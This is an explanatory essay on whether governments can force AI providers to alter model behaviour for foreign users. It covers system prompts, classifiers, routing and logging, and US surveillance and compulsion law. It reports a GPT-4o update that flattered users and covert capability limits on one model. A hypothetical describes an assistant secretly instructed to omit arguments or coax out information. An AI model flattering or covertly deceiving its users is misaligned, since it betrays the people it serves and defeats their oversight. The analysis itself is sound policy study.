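# Whether states can compel AI providers to change how their models behave for foreign users

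## What can be changed in a deployed model, and what a government can demand

A large language model answers requests written in ordinary language. Its behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, and few organisations can afford to train the best models. Most people and public bodies that use these models therefore depend on a provider (the company that runs a model as a service, or publishes it for others to run) in another country, and that company has to obey its own country's law. The government there may want the provider to hand over records of what foreign users asked, end their service, or change the answers they get. A foreign user is a person or body outside that government's territory or without its nationality.

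Whether the government can get what it wants depends on both engineering and law. Even a change that takes an engineer ten minutes may have no clear legal basis. Ending all service to a country may be plainly lawful, but it can't be kept secret.

### Where a provider can change a model's behaviour

Most advanced models are hosted, meaning they run on the provider's computers and users reach them over the internet. A request to a hosted model passes through several systems before an answer comes back, and the provider controls all of them. The speeds below are rough and assume the provider already has its tools in place.

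| Place | Speed of a change | One country or one account? | Would the user notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (a newly trained model) | Months to train, about a day to swap in | Yes, by running a second model | Usually, if skill or tone shifts broadly |
| Later training | Days to weeks | Yes | Less likely if the change is narrow |
| Hidden instructions | Minutes to hours | Yes | Only if the change is crude or the instructions are public |
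| Safety classifiers | Hours to days | Yes | If the provider shows a notice |
| Routing to another model | Immediate, message by message | Yes | If the provider labels the answer |
| Logging | Hours to days | Yes | No |
| Access | Minutes to hours | Yes | At once |

The first stage of training is long and expensive and produces a general model, and a later stage shapes how that model behaves. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, explained that in the later stage the model first learns from example answers. It then writes its own answers, which are scored using reward signals, and training pushes it towards the higher-scoring ones. OpenAI had made five major updates of this kind to its GPT-4o model in about a year.

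The timings of OpenAI's April 2025 update are public because the update went wrong. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and by Sunday had concluded that the model was flattering users. It edited the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It had not announced the update beforehand because it expected users to find it subtle. Before launch, it had also tested the new version on a small number of users, as is routine. Providers therefore already serve different models to chosen groups of accounts.

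The system prompt is a set of hidden instructions that the provider places before the user's conversation. It is the easiest thing to change, and most of the well-known incidents involve xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In February 2025 an employee told xAI's chatbot, Grok, to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users noticed the instruction because xAI lets them see the system prompt, Fortune (2025) reported. That May an unauthorised edit made Grok bring up "white genocide" in reply to a question about a baseball player. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) covers the episode. In July a code update restored outdated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

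People noticed these changes because they were crude, but subtler ones can take weeks to identify. In March and April 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, made its programming assistant, Claude Code, worse through three changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to keep answers short. The instruction passed weeks of internal testing, and only a broader test later showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic wrote in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the complaints were at first hard to tell from normal variation because each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule. The changes didn't affect the API, the channel through which other companies' software calls the model, so an outsider testing there would have found nothing. Anthropic needed weeks even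 with full access to its own systems, and a customer abroad would presumably have more difficulty detecting such changes.

Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block some of them. On Anthropic's Fable models, they check every request, including any files and search results the model reads. In the company's apps, a blocked request usually goes to a less capable model, and the user is notified. On the API, the request fails unless the developer has set up a substitute. Providers can update classifiers without retraining the model. According to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Anthropic changed its biology classifier in its own products on August 6, 2026, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow. For a while, the same model could therefore behave differently depending on where a customer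 bought it.

A provider can route messages to a different model without notifying the user. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that in 2025 ChatGPT was passing individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a stricter model, and that users found out only if they asked. In *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), OpenAI gave signs of acute distress as an example of what the router is meant to detect. That purpose was benign, but the same mechanism would work for any topic.

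The nearest public demonstration of covert weakening came in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and, on its own initiative, limited the model's help with building rival frontier models. Willison (2026) preserved the original wording, under which these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". The methods were rewriting the prompt, steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal state while it runs, to shift its behaviour) and a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that critics found the passage in a 319-page safety document within hours, and that Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the replacement, a visible switch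 to an older model. Users learned of the weakening because Anthropic had documented it. Fable 5 had been out for only about a day, so testing might eventually have exposed the limits, but this could have taken a while because so little traffic was expected to be affected.

Logging does not change a model's answers, so users see no sign of it. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge, hearing a copyright case brought by news publishers, ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted. The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, along with API customers without a zero-data-retention agreement. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans, or API customers with such an agreement, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the company's duty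 to keep new chats indefinitely ended that September. Under the settlement terms in MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), OpenAI continued to preserve output from certain agreed accounts and kept its older data, except data from the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland or the UK. A provider can therefore sort its logs by country and by account when a court requires it.

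Providers can also target visible changes by country, though not always accurately. In January 2026, after Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok over sexualised images, xAI said it would disable the editing of real people into revealing clothes wherever that was illegal. Kurtenbach (2026), in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, noted that the Associated Press could still use the editing tool on free accounts the next morning. OpenAI is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), it promised to tell users of its own consumer products, in each answer, when it has left something out for legal reasons. OpenAI has also promised never to use system messages to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity on purpose, but no law backs these company commitments.

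### What a government can demand

Governments' demands fall into six kinds.

- A disclosure order makes the provider hand over data that it already holds.
- Continuing surveillance makes it help copy new data as the data arrive.
- A cut-off order makes it stop serving some or all users. The US order of June 2026 that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most capable models was one.
- An alteration order makes it change the model or the systems around it.
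- A secret alteration order does the same and adds a gag order, a legal ban on telling anyone about the demand.
- Leverage gets a change by threatening or lifting some other measure, without ordering the change.

Officials can order only what a statute authorizes, so the power to demand one of these changes does not by itself allow them to demand another. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) distinguishes US powers to cut off service from powers to obtain data. Cut-offs rest on sanctions and export-control law, which forbids a company to supply certain parties. Access to data rests on the CLOUD Act, which covers data that US providers hold abroad, and on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which compels help with surveillance of foreigners. On this account, neither group of laws requires a company to build something different. An order to alter a model would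 have to, since someone must write the instruction, train the model or tune the classifier.

These categories sometimes overlap. The OpenAI preservation order was about evidence for a lawsuit, but it changed what happened when a user pressed "delete". They overlap much more when governments use leverage, because a government that can forbid a service can offer to allow it in exchange for changes it has no power to order. Sometimes the threat alone is enough. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed cutting the Swiss bank MBaer off from the dollar system. By Chavez's account, the bank dropped its appeal against losing its Swiss licence the next day and went into liquidation, and the Treasury never finalised the measure.

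Italy's competition authority obtained commitments from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, that extended to how it trains its models. The authority had accused DeepSeek of warning users too little about false answers. It closed the case after DeepSeek offered the commitments, but kept the option of reopening it and imposing a fine of up to €10 million. Some commitments changed only the interface, such as showing warnings in Italian to anyone who has an Italian internet address or writes a prompt in Italian, as reported in The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026). Others concerned training, including how DeepSeek filters its data and which question-and-answer pairs it trains on, according to Mondaq's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*. It is harder to know whether the training changed much. Fang Liang of the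 consultancy Concordia AI called the interface changes relatively easy and the technical ones "harder to guarantee", in the South China Morning Post report that The Star republished.

### How a state gets a hold on a provider

A demand has little force if the state cannot punish refusal. The most direct source of leverage is incorporation, since a company must obey the law of the place where it is registered. Large providers divide themselves into separate companies partly by jurisdiction. OpenAI (2025) tells law-enforcement agencies that its US company operates under US law, while an Irish company serves users in the EEA and Switzerland under Irish law. This arrangement gives Ireland leverage but probably does not remove US leverage, because, as Chavez argues, US legal process can obtain any data that a US company can access.

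A state can also pressure a provider through its staff, because it can summon or prosecute people on its territory. This is one reason Amazon has EU residents operate its European Sovereign Cloud. Similarly, a state can seize servers on its territory or switch them off.

A state can use its control over chips and payments to put pressure on companies that have no office there. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) reports that US export controls on Nvidia chips delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. MBaer, a Swiss bank under Swiss supervision, stood to lose access to dollars.

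The last form of leverage, access to the local market, belongs to the country where the users are. Italy used it against DeepSeek, and Malaysia and Indonesia used it against Grok. It is strongest when the market is large and the provider cares about it, because a company with few customers in a country can leave.

Contracts do little to limit these powers. Chavez points out that a sanctions order overrides any contract that conflicts with it, though a contract can delay a cut-off and make it harder to disguise.

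### Hosted and open-weight models

Nearly all of this assumes a hosted model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. After that, the provider cannot edit the user's copy, add hidden instructions, log requests or switch it off, so ordering the provider to do these things would achieve nothing. A government can still stop the provider from publishing the next version, and users still need chips to run the version they have.

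Downloading a model's weights does not remove changes made before the download. A backdoor, meaning a hidden change that affects behaviour only under chosen conditions, would be present in every copy. It would also be hard to target at particular users, because everyone gets the same file, including the government that ordered the change. Many people also use open-weight models through a company's servers. For them the model is hosted, and that company is the provider. DeepSeek, for example, publishes weights but runs its own chatbot as a hosted service.

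### An invented example

Suppose Arvenia, a grain importer, is negotiating a tariff with Belmark, a grain exporter. Arvenia's agriculture ministry drafts its trade papers with an AI assistant hosted by a company in Belmark.

Belmark could use a disclosure order to obtain the ministry's stored chats. If the contract says that the company keeps no chats, there would be little to obtain unless a court first ordered the company to start keeping them. Belmark could also use continuing surveillance to copy each new draft as officials wrote it. Both methods rely on logging and would leave the assistant's answers unchanged. A cut-off order would end the ministry's access to the assistant, and officials would notice right away.

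An open alteration order might require a classifier that blocks questions about grain subsidies from Arvenian addresses. Officials would see the refusals and complain. Under a secret order, the company could spend an afternoon adding a sentence to the ministry's account alone that tells the model to leave out the strongest arguments for a higher tariff on Belmark's grain. The drafts would still read well, and the ministry's best chance of noticing would be to put the same questions through an unconnected account and compare many answers. Attestation, a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running, could help only if it covered the model's instructions as well as its weights.

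Belmark might also get a change without ordering one. Suppose an official mentions that the company's export licence is up for review, and the company decides by itself to make the assistant more "balanced" on trade. There would be no court record, and people in Arvenia would see what looks like any other product update, which it might be.

If the ministry had run downloaded weights on its own machines, Belmark's options would be limited to what it could put into the model before release and what it could withhold afterwards. Arvenia can also put pressure on Belmark by fining or blocking it, if the Arvenian market is big enough for the company to care.

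### Questions to put to any legal tool

1. Whom does it bind? The parent company, a foreign subsidiary, a cloud reseller and an individual engineer may each fall under different law.
2. What can it order? The verb in the statute matters most: produce, preserve, assist, stop or change. A general duty to "assist" is the one to read closely, since it might stretch to altering a product.
3. Who reviews it, and when? A judge who approves an order beforehand is a stronger check than one who hears a challenge afterwards, particularly if the affected user never learns that there is anything to challenge.
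4. Is it secret? US companies may report national-security demands only in broad numerical ranges and after a delay, as Chavez notes, and they count sealed orders without describing them.
5. Has anyone used it, and against which part of the system? A law used a thousand times to obtain emails is still untested as a way to change a model. Where the law also imposes secrecy, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none.

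## Whether US data and surveillance orders can reach a model's behaviour

Three US laws come up most often when people abroad worry about American AI companies: the CLOUD Act of 2018, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), and the law that lets the FBI use a national security letter to demand basic account records without asking a judge.

The CLOUD Act, the law on national security letters and Section 702 are mainly about finding out who users are and what they write. Nothing in the first two could plausibly require a company to change a model. Section 702 is less clear, because it obliges providers to give "assistance", and no published ruling settles how much an AI company might have to build to provide it.

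### The CLOUD Act orders disclosure

Congress passed the CLOUD Act to end a dispute with Microsoft, which had refused to give prosecutors emails it stored in Ireland. An appeals court had agreed with Microsoft that a US warrant did not reach them. The Act added section 2713 to title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, which requires a provider to meet its duties to "preserve, backup, or disclose" messages and customer records in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever in the world they are.

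That sentence refers back to "the obligations of this chapter", so it creates no new kind of order, and investigators still need one of the instruments elsewhere in the chapter. The main one is in section 2703 of the U.S. Code, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*. To get the contents of a message that has been in electronic storage for 180 days or less, the government needs a search warrant. The statute allows less demanding legal process for some older messages, but large providers have generally insisted on a warrant for any content since 2010, when a federal appeals court ruled that the Constitution requires one for email.

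Investigators can also tell a provider to keep what it already has for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while they apply for an order. Section 2704, the U.S. Code's *Backup preservation*, goes a little further by allowing a subpoena or court order to require the provider to create a backup copy of the communications that investigators want. Copying a chat is much less than changing the system that wrote it, but it is about as close as the chapter comes to making a company produce something new.

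The CLOUD Act does not empower the US government to make companies install backdoors, though people often cite it as if it did. Section 2713 covers only what a company must do with data it holds, so a provider could comply fully with a CLOUD Act warrant without changing its model. Prosecutors who wanted a company to write new software would need another legal basis, most likely the All Writs Act, which dates from 1789 and gives federal courts a general power to issue orders.

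The Act lets the US sign agreements under which each country's investigators can send demands directly to the other's companies, and Chavez notes that agreements with the UK and Australia are in force. The Act is also neutral on decryption, since under section 2523 the terms of these agreements may neither require providers to be able to decrypt data nor prevent them from decrypting it. A provider that holds only encrypted files and no key can hand over only encrypted files. This protects an archive better than it protects a chatbot's users, because a hosted model normally needs the unencrypted prompt to answer it.

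A ministry that buys a "CLOUD Act-proof" service may have protected its documents, but the purchase gives it no information about whether anyone has altered the model.

Foreign users have few ways to resist a disclosure order themselves. Section 2703 gives the provider 14 days to ask a court to quash or narrow a demand for the contents of a foreigner's communications, if that person lives abroad and complying would risk breaking their country's law. The provider can do this only if that country has a CLOUD Act agreement with the US and offers US companies similar rights. For a customer in a country without an agreement, such as France or Kenya, the provider would have to rely on general arguments about respect for foreign law, which judges have discretion to weigh.

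### National security letters reach a short list of records

Under section 2709 of title 18 of the US Code, a senior FBI official can send a communications company a letter demanding a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records for calls. The official must certify that the records are relevant to an investigation into international terrorism or foreign spying, but does not need a judge's approval beforehand. The statute also mentions "electronic communication transactional records", which the FBI has sometimes read broadly. However, Justice Department lawyers concluded in 2008 that the FBI can demand only those four types of information under this section.

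The records the FBI can demand with a national security letter don't include prompts or answers. A letter to an AI company could therefore help the FBI identify the person behind an account, which may be valuable in itself, but it couldn't compel the company to hand over that person's chats, let alone change the model.

The FBI can attach a gag order to these letters by certifying that disclosure might endanger national security, an investigation, diplomatic relations or someone's life. The company may still tell its lawyers and the staff it needs to comply. Under section 3511, a company that wants to speak can notify the government, which then has 30 days to ask a court to keep the gag in place. The judge must keep it if there is reason to believe that disclosure may cause one of those harms, which is not a demanding standard. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York,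 received a letter in 2004 and could not describe everything the FBI had asked for until late 2015. Congress now requires the FBI to review gags three years into an investigation and again when it closes.

### Section 702 compels assistance

Under Section 702, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court a certification once a year, along with rules for choosing targets and handling what the agencies collect. The judges review the rules but do not see a list of individual targets. If the court approves, the two officials can send written directives to providers for up to a year.

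The targets must be non-US persons (roughly, people who are neither citizens nor permanent residents) whom the agencies reasonably believe to be abroad. They don't have to be suspected of anything, as long as a significant purpose of the collection is to obtain foreign intelligence. That includes information about a foreign power that relates to US foreign affairs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). If an invented ministry like Arvenia's were preparing for tariff talks with the United States, its draft position would easily fit this definition.

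Under the U.S. Code's *Procedures for targeting certain persons outside the United States*, a directive can require a provider to immediately provide "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary to accomplish the acquisition". The provider must help in a way that protects the secrecy of the collection and causes "a minimum of interference" with the target's service. The government pays the provider at the going rate, and nobody can sue the provider for help it gave in accordance with the directive.

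A company that objects to a surveillance order can petition the surveillance court. A judge initially reviews the petition within five days and normally decides any serious challenge within 30, and either side can appeal. A company that loses and still refuses to comply risks being held in contempt. The filings are sealed, and the judge can read the government's classified arguments without showing them to the company. The targeted user does not take part in the case and will almost certainly never learn of it.

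Companies sometimes succeed in challenging surveillance directives. In 2022 a surveillance court judge narrowed a directive after agreeing with an unnamed company that it was not an "electronic communication service provider" for some of what the directive covered. An appeals panel upheld the decision in 2023 and said Congress could update the law, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The published rulings do not identify the service at issue, but unnamed sources said it was a data centre, according to NCJA's *Privacy advocates dispute data center provision in wiretap bill*.

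Congress responded with an amendment in April 2024. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* now also cover any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications. Hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants are exempt. The Justice Department promised senators that it would use the new wording only for the type of service in the court case, but Congress didn't write that promise into the statute. The amendment widened the range of companies that must assist but did not change the meaning of "assistance".

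#### The lapse of June 2026

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to renew it. Collection continues because orders and directives already in force last until their own expiry dates, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The court reportedly approved another year of surveillance in March, and Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) gives the end date as 17 March 2027.

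Companies that now refuse to cooperate, as some commentators suggested they might, would probably lose in court. The Congressional Research Service points out that the immunity from lawsuits continues for existing directives, and that the surveillance court can still enforce them. The same question arose in 2008, when an earlier temporary law expired while the government was trying to force a company to comply. The surveillance court held that the old directives still bound the company.

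If Congress does nothing, then after March the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. This would make a large difference to a foreign journalist, engineer or private company, but much less to a ministry, because FISA counts a foreign government and its components as foreign powers. Those orders also carry a duty to give technical assistance, in nearly the same words as Section 702, so the question of what a provider might have to build will remain after Section 702 expires.

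According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), intelligence officials asked Congress in November to restore Section 702, and as of 18 November it was undecided whether the renewal would go into the annual defence bill. The senior Democrats on both intelligence committees want a renewal this year, while Senator Ron Wyden and others are holding out for major reforms, including a warrant requirement for searching Americans' communications. That requirement would do very little for foreign users. A proposal in Senate bill S. 3893 to narrow the definition of a provider matters more to them, though it has had far less attention.

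Foreign users' other protections are even weaker. Chavez notes that the requirement that surveillance of foreigners be necessary and proportionate, and the court that reviews their complaints, both depend on an executive order that any president could repeal. A separate order, Executive Order 12333, covers spying that US agencies do abroad by tapping networks themselves, which doesn't require a provider's help.

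### Whether a chatbot company counts as a provider

Congress wrote the basic definitions in 1986, with email and rented computer time in mind. An electronic communication service lets its users send or receive messages. The U.S. Code defines a remote computing service as one that offers the public "computer storage or processing services". It is unsettled which of these a chatbot company provides, or whether it always provides either.

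A plain chatbot resembles remote computing more than email, because no other person receives the prompt. The user sends in text, and the company's machines process it and store the result. But the disclosure rules cover material that a remote computing company holds "solely for the purpose of providing storage or computer processing services", if the company isn't authorised to access the contents in order to provide any other service. Many companies train later models on chats from their consumer chatbots, which is arguably another service. Chats under a business contract that forbids training fit the statute better, so the customers with the strictest privacy terms may be the ones most clearly covered by the CLOUD Act.

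If the statute did not cover a company, prosecutors could still use an ordinary search warrant or a grand jury subpoena, and US courts have long ordered companies to produce documents they control overseas. But the statute's ban on voluntarily giving users' messages to the government would not apply, so a foreign user might well be worse off.

The classification matters more for national security letters, because section 2709 covers communication services but not remote computing services. A company that offered only a plain chatbot would have a decent argument that the FBI can't send it a letter. The argument weakens if the product also hosts group chats or sends email for its users.

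There is much less doubt that Section 702 covers a company that runs a hosted model. Its definition includes remote computing services without the condition about other uses, and the 2024 amendment would probably cover such a company even if the rest of the definition did not. Someone who only publishes weights has no access to the equipment that carries a downloader's chats, and so has nothing to collect.

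### What AI companies have had to keep and hand over

In October 2025, Forbes revealed the first known US warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. Homeland Security agents were looking for the administrator of a child-abuse website, who had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and had shared two harmless prompts with the answers. The warrant directed OpenAI to identify the person who had typed the prompts and to supply that person's other chats and payment details. OpenAI produced a spreadsheet in response. Investigators can therefore start from a known piece of text and trace it back to an account.

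OpenAI reported only 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024, and disclosed information from 132 accounts. Those were ordinary requests, mostly from police. Companies may report national security demands in very wide ranges. A company that combines all such demands in a six-month report may use bands of 250, starting with 0 to 249, so one that received no demands can publish the same figure as one that received 200. A company must also wait 540 days before counting the first FISA order for a new product. If an AI company received its first directive for a newly launched assistant today, it could not include that directive in its reports until the middle of 2028.

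The older cloud companies have a longer record. Chavez found that Microsoft's report for the second half of 2025 discloses a case in which the company handed over a European business customer's content. Google has gone to a federal appeals court to fight gag orders covering its business customers' data. These reports count disclosures, and none of their standard categories would cover an order to change how a product behaves. Even an honest report with zero in every category is therefore no evidence about whether a company has been ordered to change its product.

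The order that most changed how a chatbot company handled foreign users' data came from a private lawsuit. In *New York Times v. OpenAI*, a copyright case, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep deleted chats, which the publishers wanted as evidence of how ChatGPT used their articles. She relied on a court's ordinary power over evidence, not the CLOUD Act. Her May 2025 order made no exception for foreigners and applied even where privacy laws would have required OpenAI to delete the data. A district judge upheld it that June.

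For about four months, OpenAI kept chats that users on the covered plans had deleted, even if those users lived in Berlin, Nairobi or São Paulo, because of a dispute between American companies. The settlement later exempted older European chats, but not chats from users in Nairobi or São Paulo. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats from an earlier period, with identifying details removed.

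The case shows that a US judge can quickly make a provider change its logging worldwide under rules unrelated to national security. It involved no surveillance, and nobody asked OpenAI to change the model. The case was public because civil litigation usually is.

### When monitoring becomes modification

The strongest argument that surveillance law can reach a model is that providers often have to do engineering work to assist with surveillance. Suppose a directive names an account whose contract promises that the provider keeps no chats. With no stored chats to hand over, the provider would have to alter its logging system to copy that account's chats as they arrive. The statute requires "facilities" and "assistance" as well as information, and a court would very probably find that it covers this change. The model's answers would stay the same, but the service would no longer match what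 the customer had agreed to.

Yahoo provides a precedent for going further, since a surveillance order reportedly led it to repurpose safety filters that ran on everyone's messages. Reuters reported in 2016 that Yahoo had secretly built software the year before to scan all its customers' incoming email for something US intelligence wanted. Later reporting traced the demand to an individual FISA court order, separate from Section 702, and said Yahoo had adapted the tool from its existing filters for spam and child-abuse images. Yahoo called the Reuters story misleading.

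AI companies run filters on nearly every request. A classifier that detects bomb-making questions could also detect a phrase in a draft treaty and silently copy the conversation. This would change the system around the model, and would probably also count as assistance.

An assistant could collect more information if it asked for more. A hidden instruction might have it casually ask the Arvenian official what tariff the ministry would settle for. An assistant with access to the ministry's files might open more of them than the task needs, which would bring them onto the provider's computers. These changes would alter the model's behaviour, and the government could argue that they were necessary to acquire the intelligence. It could also cite the duty of secrecy as a reason to hide them.

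A court should reject that argument, and probably would. "Acquisition" most naturally means collecting communications that the target makes anyway, and getting the service to draw out new ones is closer to running an informant. The requirement of minimum interference is another possible ground for rejecting it. In 2003 a federal appeals court considered almost the same words in the ordinary wiretap law, after the FBI had used a car's built-in emergency system to listen to people inside. The court held that the company could not be forced to help because the listening stopped the system from working for the driver. But that interference was close to total, and the court accepted that some interference is lawful, so the ruling may not protect an assistant that still works while asking one extra question.

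Covertly weakening a model is much further from the statute's text. Making the ministry's drafts worse, or leaving out its best arguments, would acquire no information, so it is hard to see how it could be "necessary to accomplish the acquisition" on any reading. A provider that did it anyway would risk being sued, because the immunity from lawsuits covers only help given in accordance with a directive. The company's lawyers would therefore have a good reason to refuse, if they were shown the request.

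## Whether the US can order a company to retrain or weaken its model

Surveillance law gives the US government no clear way to change what a model tells foreign users. Officials would probably turn to two broader laws, the All Writs Act of 1789 and the Defense Production Act of 1950. No US court has publicly decided whether the government can use either law to force a company to retrain a model. Based on older cases, a judge might well order a small technical change to help carry out a search warrant, but would probably refuse to make a company degrade its product. The government came closest to testing these powers in 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic.

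### The All Writs Act

The All Writs Act lets federal courts issue orders that are "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". Prosecutors mostly use it to make third parties help carry out a warrant. A court can't issue an order under the Act alone, because the order has to aid some other proceeding.

The Supreme Court set the test in *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977). FBI agents investigating an illegal gambling business wanted to record the numbers dialled from two phones, and the phone company refused to lease them the lines they needed to do it discreetly. The Court voted five to four to uphold an order requiring the company to help. It found that the company was not too far removed from the case, since the suspects were using its network. The burden was small because the FBI would pay and the company already used the same recording devices in its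 own business. The FBI also had no other practical way to get the numbers. The majority added that courts may not impose unreasonable burdens on outsiders.

An AI company might do worse under this test than people expect. If a suspect uses its assistant, the company is about as close to the case as the phone company was. The burden depends on which part of the system has to change. Training a new model takes months, but adding a sentence to one account's hidden instructions takes minutes, so the company could hardly call that a burden. The burden test therefore gives a company much stronger grounds for resisting an order to change a model's weights than an order to change the systems around them.

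The need for an underlying case gives foreign users more protection. Investigators use warrants to find evidence, and making the Arvenian ministry's tariff papers worse would not uncover any, so the court would have no warrant to aid.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, added a limit in *The Company v. United States* (2003), the case about listening through a car's emergency system. The judges were interpreting wiretap law, but the majority also said more generally that the duty to help the police had never extended to completely disrupting a service a company provides to its customers. This limit, too, would do little to protect a user whose assistant kept working but gave worse advice.

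### The Apple cases

In February 2016 Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym, after hearing only the government's side, ordered Apple to write software that would weaken the security of a locked iPhone held by the FBI. One of the two attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, had used the phone for work. The software would disable the phone's automatic erasure, remove the delays between wrong passcodes and let the FBI enter guesses electronically.

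Apple estimated that the job would take six to ten staff two to four weeks. It argued that Congress had never authorised such an order, that the software would endanger every other iPhone owner if it leaked, and that making engineers write code against their company's views was compelled speech. The day before the hearing in March, the Justice Department asked for a delay because someone had offered it another way into the phone. A week later it had the data and dropped the case.

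Meanwhile, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein in Brooklyn had refused a similar request in a drug case. The facts there were better for the government, because Apple already knew how to get past the phone's older software. Orenstein ruled mainly that courts can't use the All Writs Act to supply a power that Congress has considered and withheld. A 1994 law makes phone carriers keep their networks open to wiretaps but exempts "information services", and Congress had debated wider duties without enacting them. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Orenstein as writing that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". Prosecutors asked a higher judge to review the refusal, but withdrew the request in April 2016 after someone gave them the passcode.

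No appeals court ruled on either order because the government got into both phones first. Magistrate judges' decisions don't bind other courts, so the question is still open.

Orenstein's argument would apply fairly well to AI, because the 1994 law defines an information service as one that offers a capability for "generating" or "transforming" information, among other things, which reasonably describes a chatbot. Apple's warning about the risk to other people's phones would apply less well, because a hidden instruction on one hosted account never leaves the provider's computers and so couldn't leak the way an unlocking tool could.

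### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act would give the government a stronger case, because Congress wrote it to compel companies. It dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct private industry for national defence, with criminal penalties for companies that refuse. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, says its main authority is in Title I, at 50 U.S.C. § 4511, which contains three powers.

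- Priority puts a government order ahead of a company's other customers. The government uses it routinely, including for software.
- Compelled contracting lets the president "require acceptance and performance" of a contract by any company he finds capable of it.
- Allocation lets him decide who gets which goods, services and facilities, and on what terms, as far as he thinks national defence requires. The government rationed copper and aluminium this way in the Korean War and has barely used the power since, apart from the Covid pandemic.

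President Biden applied the Defense Production Act to AI in 2023, when he ordered companies to report on their training runs and safety tests. That order makes it hard to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all. But he relied on the Act's power to gather information, in Title VII, and a duty to report on a model is far milder than a duty to change it.

The Pentagon's threat could mean it wants the same model without the contract terms that limit its use, or a model retrained to drop its refusals. The table roughly estimates how each power would fare.

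| Power | Same model, no contractual limits | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | Weak, since it mainly decides who gets served first | Very weak |
| Compelled contracting | Arguable | Weak, unless a company can be made to supply a new product |
| Allocation | The government's best argument | Weak, since the retrained model doesn't exist yet |

#### The same model on different terms

The government would argue that removing contractual limits doesn't change the product, because the model keeps the same weights and abilities. Anthropic would reply that the limits are part of what it sells, and that nobody can buy Claude without them. The rules under the Act give Anthropic some support, because they let a company reject a priority order from a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

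Those rules matter less to the allocation power, since the president can allocate services "upon such conditions" as he chooses. Rozenshtein thinks this wording somewhat favours the government. He also cites Charlie Bullock, who has analysed how the Act applies to AI and thinks neither side has "a slam dunk".

#### A retrained model

The dispute over retraining is mostly about whether the government can use the Act to make a company supply something it doesn't already produce. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest court, has documented that the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) think it can. Baker disagrees, arguing that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to require this. The rules again lean towards the company, which may normally reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed".

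The major questions doctrine strengthens Baker's point. Under this doctrine, courts want clear words from Congress before they accept that an old or vague law gives the executive vast power. It figured in the Supreme Court's recent ruling against the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. The government would answer that Congress passed this Act precisely to direct the economy, so the Act plainly authorises some compulsion. That is a good answer for priority orders, but it gets weaker as a demand moves further from existing products, and retraining is a long way from them.

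The government's one textual argument is that retraining counts as a service, because the Act defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item. A court that accepted this would still have to decide whether to make a company build something at odds with its own product, which is what troubled Orenstein. An order to retrain would be easier to defend under this Act than under the All Writs Act, but the government would still probably lose.

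#### A weaker model for foreign users

Neither of the Pentagon's possible demands involved making a model worse for anyone else. But the allocation power can hurt foreign customers. In April 2020, FEMA used it to stop exporters from sending certain masks and gloves abroad without its approval. A president could in theory reserve scarce computing power for American users in the same way, although export controls are the more obvious tool for cutting off foreign users.

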